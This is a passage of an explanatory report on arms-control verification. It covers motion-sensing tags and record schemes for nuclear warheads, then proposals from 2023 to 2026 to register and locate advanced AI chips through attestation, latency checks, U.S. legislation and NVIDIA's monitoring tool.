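where *a* is the acceleration. To cover 100 kilometers in 24 hours, *a* needs to be only about 5 millionths of *g*, half of what the sensor could detect. But no truck or train could come close to such a smooth ride, since every bend, bump and change of speed would produce far larger accelerations.

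### The later prototypes

Jordan's motion sensor was connected to a portable computer, and Sandia planned to build the rest of the tag around it. Alexander Glaser, who led the Princeton work, said in Princeton University's *Princeton’s “Dinky” train helps nuclear arms control researchers* (2020) that Sandia apparently never built a complete prototype.

The State Department paid for the revival. Glaser (2021), in slides on the project, put the total at $150,000, compared with the $30 million spent on START tags. The team connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, to an $8,600 commercial motion sensor. A green light meant the tag had not moved during the required period, yellow meant the period was not over, and red meant the tag had moved. Sandia designed an aluminum case with places for seals. To make each tag hard to copy, the team planned to use Sandia's reflective particle tag,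 the patch of plastic and mineral flakes from the START program, which would go on a box instead of a missile.

The team required the tag to report any movement of more than one meter and to ignore anything under 75 centimeters. DeLand and colleagues admitted that these distances were somewhat arbitrary, since nobody had studied the sites where the tags would be used. The team tried two ways of processing the data, one that estimated how far the tag had traveled and one that looked for patterns typical of movement. The slides describe this work as initial testing, which had yet to establish the smallest movement the tag could detect. The 2017 report also called for more testing to determine how often the tag would raise a false alarm or miss a real move.

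Glaser and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, then built a much cheaper version, described in *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* (2020). The $200 device was an aluminum cube with five accelerometers on a steel plate. It easily detected Glaser pushing it by hand but did not detect his car driving over a speed bump beside it. To test heavier traffic, the researchers put tags beside the track of Princeton's commuter train, whose two cars weigh about as much as a mobile missile launcher. The tags sensed the train but did not register it as movement of the tags themselves. Glaser said the software could also detect a very slight push while a heavy vehicle went by.

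These tests support the claim that a cheap sensor can filter out traffic. They are weaker evidence that it can detect theft, because the university's account doesn't report the rate of missed movements or describe any attempt by an outside team to defeat the tag.

### Fake warheads and other objections

Critics have repeatedly pointed out that the owner could replace real warheads with mock-ups. The inspectors would count 50 objects and 50 tags without knowing that ten were fakes. The swap would not give the owner more warheads at first, but if the treaty later required it to dismantle ten, it could hand over the fakes and keep the real ones.

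DeLand and colleagues replied that the hidden warheads would need a separate, secret system of storage and maintenance. They also suggested sealing warhead containers or testing a random sample with radiation detectors. Either measure would require new equipment and make inspections more intrusive, which the Buddy Tag was supposed to avoid. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that New START allowed only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

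Another criticism is that declarations alone might work just as well. If the owner had to declare the number of warheads at every site when inspectors named the site they would visit, the declared numbers could not add up to more than 50, and inspectors would find the extra warheads at any site that held more than its declared number. DeLand and colleagues answered that tags provide independent evidence that the weapons inspectors see belong to the permitted total. More convincingly, they also answered that tags could verify the limit without requiring the owner to reveal how many warheads it keeps at each site.

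Warheads are smaller than missiles and would fit in many more rooms, vehicles and crates, so the search would be more intrusive and it would be harder to stop someone from driving a warhead out before the inspectors arrived. The project did not study how to monitor the site until they arrived. It also left open what to do about warheads already on the road when an inspection begins, whose tags would correctly show that they had moved.

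Three engineers, including Jordan, reviewed the design for Sandia. They warned that an owner might push a tag a little, rotate it and push it again so that the recorded movements canceled out, and they advised measuring rotation as well. They also asked whether a satellite navigation receiver costing less than $20 could replace the motion sensor. The receiver would be accurate to only a few meters, which is enough to tell one site from another. But it would need a satellite signal, which a bunker would block and an owner could try to fake.

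The reviewers agreed that the scheme depended on the tag's case and identifier. If the owner could open a tag unnoticed, it could alter the motion sensor, and if it could copy a tag, it would not need to move any tags. The laboratories had faced the same forgery problem with missile tags, although a purpose-built box is easier to protect than a patch on a missile.

### Radio waves and sealed records

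Other researchers have looked for ways to monitor stored warheads without tagging them. Princeton University's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons Stockpiles With Radio Waves* describes a method from 2023 in which radio waves bounce around a storage room. A change in the pattern of reflections suggests that someone has disturbed the room's contents. The researchers tested the method in Germany on a container of movable barrels, according to GPS Daily's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*. It could show that a stockpile had stayed the same since the first reading, but not that the objects were real warheads.

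Perry and Zhukov proposed a "Warhead Passport," a secret record of each warhead's history. Whenever the owner moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it records the time, place, type of work and other details, and sends the other side a code calculated from the record. The code reveals nothing about the record's contents, but if the owner later changes the record, the code no longer matches. Each record also includes the previous record's code, which links the records in a chain. With each code, the owner sends a mathematical proof that the hidden record follows the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead went to a permitted kind of site.

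At agreed intervals, each side can ask to see parts of some of the other's records. In Perry and Zhukov's example, the United States takes a warhead out of service at the Pantex plant in Texas and repairs it, sending Russia a code each time. Russia later asks for the location and type of work in the second record, and for its link to the first. It learns that the Americans repaired a warhead in Texas and that both records concern the same warhead, but not which one. If a blizzard delays a Russian train beyond the permitted travel time, Russia can't produce the usual proof and must disclose and explain an exception. Each code combines an American method with a Russian one because neither government would trust the other's code-making method.

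The researchers demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023. It deals well with the fear of revealing where warheads are, which also made governments wary of tags. But the mathematics can check only what the owner enters. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries already keep accurate internal records, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons and a false second set would be risky to maintain. That is a good reason to trust the records of warheads in the normal system, but it is much less reassuring about a few that a government has deliberately left out, since tracking those would need only a short secret list. The passports also depend on both governments to keep sending the codes, just as New START's database depended on notifications until 2023.

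## Proposals to register individual AI chips, 2023–2026

Training one of the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), working together in a data center. The American company NVIDIA designs many of the best. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful chips to China, and some researchers want international limits on how anyone uses such chips. Both policies require knowing where the chips are. Since 2023, researchers have proposed registries that link each chip's identity to its owner and location, and some borrowed ideas from nuclear treaties. By early December 2026, the U.S. Congress was close to requiring a way to track advanced chips sold abroad.

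### What researchers took from nuclear treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how governments checked compliance with nuclear agreements, including START and New START. It concludes that verifying rules on AI chips could become no harder than problems governments have already managed with nuclear weapons, but only after much preparation. Engineers would need ways to check a chip without exposing its user's data. Governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, so they could expand it quickly if they later wanted a strict one. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar by inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

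Baker also estimated that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as existing nuclear inspections, or less. This rough estimate assumed that the rules covered only large-scale AI development and that developers could not get around them by using ordinary computer chips.

In the same year, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a version in which an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work. A broken chip or a slow network could also delay an answer, so the auditor would need a way to tell these causes apart. Baker thought Shavit's approach might be feasible but needed more research and development.

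Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The agreement would begin with unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips. The second phase would add random audits and a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has held each chip. The third would add security features on the chips.

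The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to find existing AI chips, consolidate them and track new ones. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A larger cluster found anywhere else would be a violation, much as an untagged missile would be under Fetter and Garwin's scheme. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant features to do part of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the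 political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Following one chip

The manufacturer of a hypothetical GPU, number G-2087, enters it in the registry when it leaves the factory. When a cloud company in Malaysia buys it, the entry shows the company's name and the address of its data center. If the company sells the GPU, both buyer and seller report the transfer. If the GPU fails, the repair shop reports whether it fixed, replaced or scrapped it.

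Suppose the Malaysian company secretly sends G-2087 to Shanghai. The registry will still list the GPU in Malaysia. If an inspector picks that number and asks to see the GPU, the company won't be able to produce it.

In a 2026 case, Bloomberg reported finding restricted NVIDIA hardware in a Shanghai data center, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, on the website Lowyat.NET. Gigabyte, a server maker, then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte could therefore use its own records to trace the servers to their first buyer, but it did so publicly only after they turned up in China. Random checks in Malaysia might have revealed earlier that they were missing.

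The number could go in several places. The computing circuits are on a piece of silicon inside a protective package, which is attached to a circuit board in a server. A label on the board is easy to read once the server is open, but someone could peel it off or move the package to another board. A marking on the package is harder to separate from the silicon. An identity stored in the silicon itself stays with the computing circuits, so it is equivalent to a number on a missile's first stage. A number on the server is more like one on the launch canister.

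### Chips that prove their identity

A stored identity can be made harder to forge than a printed one. The manufacturer can give each chip a secret key, a long number that never leaves the chip, and publish a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with that key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key. Only a chip with the right key can produce a valid signature. The random number changes every time, so a forger can't reuse an old signature.

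Identifying a chip by its cryptographic signature avoids two problems with the missile tags of the 1980s and 1990s. A signature is either valid or invalid, so inspectors don't have to decide whether two slightly different images come from the same tag. The laboratories also found it hard to tie an electronic tag to a missile, but here the limited item is a chip, so the key can be part of it.

NVIDIA already sells chips with some of these features. NVIDIA says that in its GPU Health service, software on the server collects evidence about a GPU and signs it using certificates stored on the device. It says Fleet Intelligence, a related tool for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, compares such evidence with reference records held by a remote service. Engineers call this kind of check attestation. *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide by the software vendor Saturn Cloud, lists attestation as available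 only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't attest it.

A signature proves who is answering but not where the chip is. For that, an inspector can measure how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the question and answer together take *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

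*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometers.

If a trusted computer in Singapore gets a valid answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. A strict time limit would also expose the trick that worried Fetter and Garwin, in which a cheat relays the question to a genuine tag far away.

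The method may not show which country a chip is in, since the area within 400 kilometers of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Network delays can also make an honest owner's chip look too far away. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore can use it to answer on time while the chip runs in Shanghai.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and data from the server to judge whether chips are where they should be. By NVIDIA's count, the tool covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs by November 2026. That is good evidence that the software runs on real equipment at a large scale, but it offers little evidence that the tool would catch a smuggler, because the customers had mostly chosen to use it and had little reason to attack it.

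The hardware has also had some independent testing. The H100 passed FIPS 140-3, an American government standard for protecting sensitive data, at Level 2 of four, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which helped NVIDIA through the process. But the standard covers how a device protects its cryptography, not whether it reports its location correctly. A chip's owner could have years alone with it, as the laboratories assumed for missile tags, and passing at Level 2 doesn't show that a key would survive an attack that long.

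There is less support for Shavit's questions about undeclared training runs and for the tamper-resistant features that Scher and colleagues want. Both remain proposals, as do Belfield's registry and chain of custody.

### The American bill and NVIDIA's tool

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before their export. It also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it could apply to an older chip when its owner sold it, but not to one that stayed where it was. The bill called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time but did not specify which.

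The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in 2026. The bill would require manufacturers to report credible information about chips going to prohibited users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defense act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the bill and two related ones with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

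On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defense package. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, this was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the package, as it had done every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the final version calls for a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring is closer to a registry, since a company might meet the requirement with good records and regular checks, without chips that report their position.

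A few days earlier, on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA had announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, which it had launched as an optional service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, had thought the optional version unlikely to do much against smuggling because data center operators could decline to install it. Under the new requirement, neoclouds would use the software to show the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA also promised to keep checking equipment at customers' sites after delivery.

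The requirement answers Jacobs's objection for neoclouds but doesn't cover other customers, and a smuggler would try to buy through a company it doesn't cover. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA had not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install the tool if that helped customers get export approval (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He was more worried that new export rules for Malaysia and other countries would delay customers who had already passed background checks.

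### How chips differ from missiles

New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By comparison, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies alone between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited by RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Not all of the approved chips were necessarily delivered.

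| | Missiles under START and New START | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Hundreds in each large arsenal | Hundreds of thousands in six months of export approvals |
| Size | Up to about 20 meters or more | Small enough for one person to carry |
| Makers | A few plants, all working for governments | One to three companies at many steps of production |
| Owners | National governments | Companies in many countries, which may rent chips to others |
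| Existing stock | Owners declared it when the treaty began | Scattered among many owners, with no shared list |
| Resale | None | Chips can pass through several buyers and countries |
| Repair | Mostly at declared sites | In data centers and workshops |
| Place for the identity | Canister, first stage or both | Board, package or silicon |

The best reason to think a registry could work is that few companies are involved in making AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the process have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on one international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Satellites are much less useful for chips than for missiles, because they can photograph a large data center but can't count the GPUs inside.

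Thousands of chips working together are much harder to hide than a single chip because they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Belfield also acknowledges that chips would be easier to hide if developers learned to train AI systems on small clusters in many places. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 chips partly to leave little room for a useful cluster outside the monitored sites, although hundreds of small groups could still add up to a large number of chips.

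### What carries over from START

Of the START practices, marking at the factory is the one best suited to chips. Under START, American inspectors at Votkinsk made their own list of the missiles leaving the plant. Inspectors at the few factories that make or package advanced chips could do the same and compare their total with the registry. The numbers would also be harder to fake than under START if the manufacturer and the owner are separate companies. The Soviet Union built, numbered and owned its missiles, so it could put the same number on two of them. A Malaysian cloud company can't make a new NVIDIA key, so the identity of its chips works more like a tag than like the unique identifiers in the missile treaties.

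START recorded which first stage belonged in which canister, and a registry could likewise record which GPUs belong in which server. An inspector could then read one number on the outside of a server and have some idea of which GPUs were inside. Pairing would need more work for GPUs than for missiles, because operators replace faulty GPUs and the pairs would change far more often. Inspectors might mistake an honest company with poor repair records for a smuggler. A key in the silicon reduces the need for pairing because software can identify each GPU without anyone opening the server.

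Notifications would be useful but very numerous. If the seller of 20,000 GPUs reported each one separately, a single order would produce more notifications than Russia and the United States exchanged in the first nine years of New START. Companies could combine thousands of chips in one report, and computers could check the reports for contradictions, such as two owners listed for the same identifier. But missile notifications came from governments that would have to answer for false ones, while a chip may pass through a shell company that no longer exists by the time anyone asks about it.

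Inspectors could read numbers on chips as they did on missiles. The difficulty is choosing how many to read.

### How many chips to check

Richard Garwin's formula for random checks on missiles works equally well for chips. If 1 percent of the chips in a registry are missing, inspectors need 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. At ten minutes per check, that would take one inspector about 50 hours. If 0.1 percent are missing, they need 2,995 checks, or about 500 hours of work.

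The size of the stock barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Inspectors need about 299 checks to detect a 1 percent shortage among 100,000 chips or among 10 million. But 1 percent of 10 million is 100,000 chips, enough for a very large data center. If what matters is the number of chips a cheat could divert, inspectors have to check more of them as the stock grows:

| Chips in the registry | Share missing if 1,000 are gone | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
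|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | about 299 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | about 2,995 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | about 29,956 |

Detecting very small diversions requires checking a large share of the chips. Scher and colleagues propose a limit that would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 17 were missing from a stock of 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 16,000, or almost one in six.

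To check whether registered chips are missing, inspectors must draw chip numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips. Picking GPUs from the racks of a data center can't reveal missing chips, but it can show whether the chips on site are registered. A proper inspection would do both.

The calculation also assumes that an owner can't substitute another chip for a missing one. With printed labels, a company could put the chosen number on a spare GPU before the inspector reached it, or borrow a chip from another site. New START dealt with borrowing by stopping movement at a base within an hour, but a GPU carried in a bag is much harder to stop than a missile truck. A chip with a secret key is harder to impersonate. If the chips are online, software could query all of them at nearly the same time, and inspectors could use a smaller sample to check that the software's results were accurate.

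### Chips that were never registered

Checking chips against the registry cannot reveal chips that are missing from it. Inspectors could find nothing wrong with the 299 chips they chose to check while 10,000 unregistered ones ran elsewhere. NVIDIA's tool has the same limitation, because it shows only machines with GPUs enrolled in the service, according to the *User Interface Guide*.

Unregistered chips could come from stock that predates the registry, from smugglers or from an undeclared factory. The Soviet Union knew how many missiles it had when START began, but no single owner can list all the AI chips already sold.

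Baker found that an early system for checking civilian nuclear programs concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the rules after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. This suggests that a chip registry alone would do little to find a determined government's secret data center.

Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports. These methods don't depend on the owner's honesty, but they work better for large clusters than for small ones. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill, passed by the Senate, under which whistleblowers could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines if their information led to successful enforcement. The office of the bill's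 sponsor, Mike Rounds, cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At the H100's 2025 price, $100 million would buy about 3,200 chips. Moving that many takes drivers, warehouse staff and technicians, any of whom might report the smuggling for the reward.

### Tracking, hidden access and trade secrets

Chip owners have more to fear from spying than missile owners did, because the chip that would identify itself also handles their data. In August 2025, NVIDIA objected to proposals for "kill switches," which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The company argued that any hidden access would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against tracking features and possible "backdoors," Vietnam Star reported.

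A location check is different from a kill switch. Jacobs reports that NVIDIA's monitoring software can't switch a GPU off or change how it works. Customers install the software themselves and can examine its code, which safeguards against hidden functions in the software but can't prove that the chip has none. Smugglers can also read the code, which makes cheating easier to plan, so a good design would rely on keeping the keys secret rather than the software.

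A plain serial number printed on a board raises fewer fears because it can't transmit anything. It can still reveal business secrets if a government learns how many chips a company has and where they are. Baker notes that countries accepted greater intrusion under nuclear treaties, when nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. A printed number is also the easiest identifier to forge, and an inspector has to enter the data center to read it. Baker expected chip users to worry about having inspectors near sensitive information even if the inspection method was safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan risks leaking secrets.

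Shavit's approach would reveal much less to an auditor, on the same principle as the Buddy Tag. If it worked, it would resolve much of the concern about trade secrets, but engineers would have to show that the answers were reliable and that nobody could use the questions to extract other information.

The chip industry also objects on commercial grounds. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the bill's security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." NVIDIA's announcement weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible, at least for cooperative customers with recent chips. The claim that they are untested is stronger, because a check that works with cooperative customers may fail against smugglers.

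The former congressman also warned that buyers would turn to chips without American tracking. He had voted in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites, and foreign companies responded by selling satellites without American parts. He noted that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These shipments show that Chinese buyers have an alternative, and that an American registry would miss a large and growing number of chips. The Chip Security Act can't have caused the growth, because it was not yet law.

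START let each side inspect the other's missiles. The American bill would let the United States track chips abroad without offering other countries anything similar, so China has little reason to help. A registry that both governments accepted would have to include Huawei's chips, and a Chinese company would make and number them and hold the records of their keys. American inspectors would read identifiers applied by the other side, as they did at Soviet missile bases.
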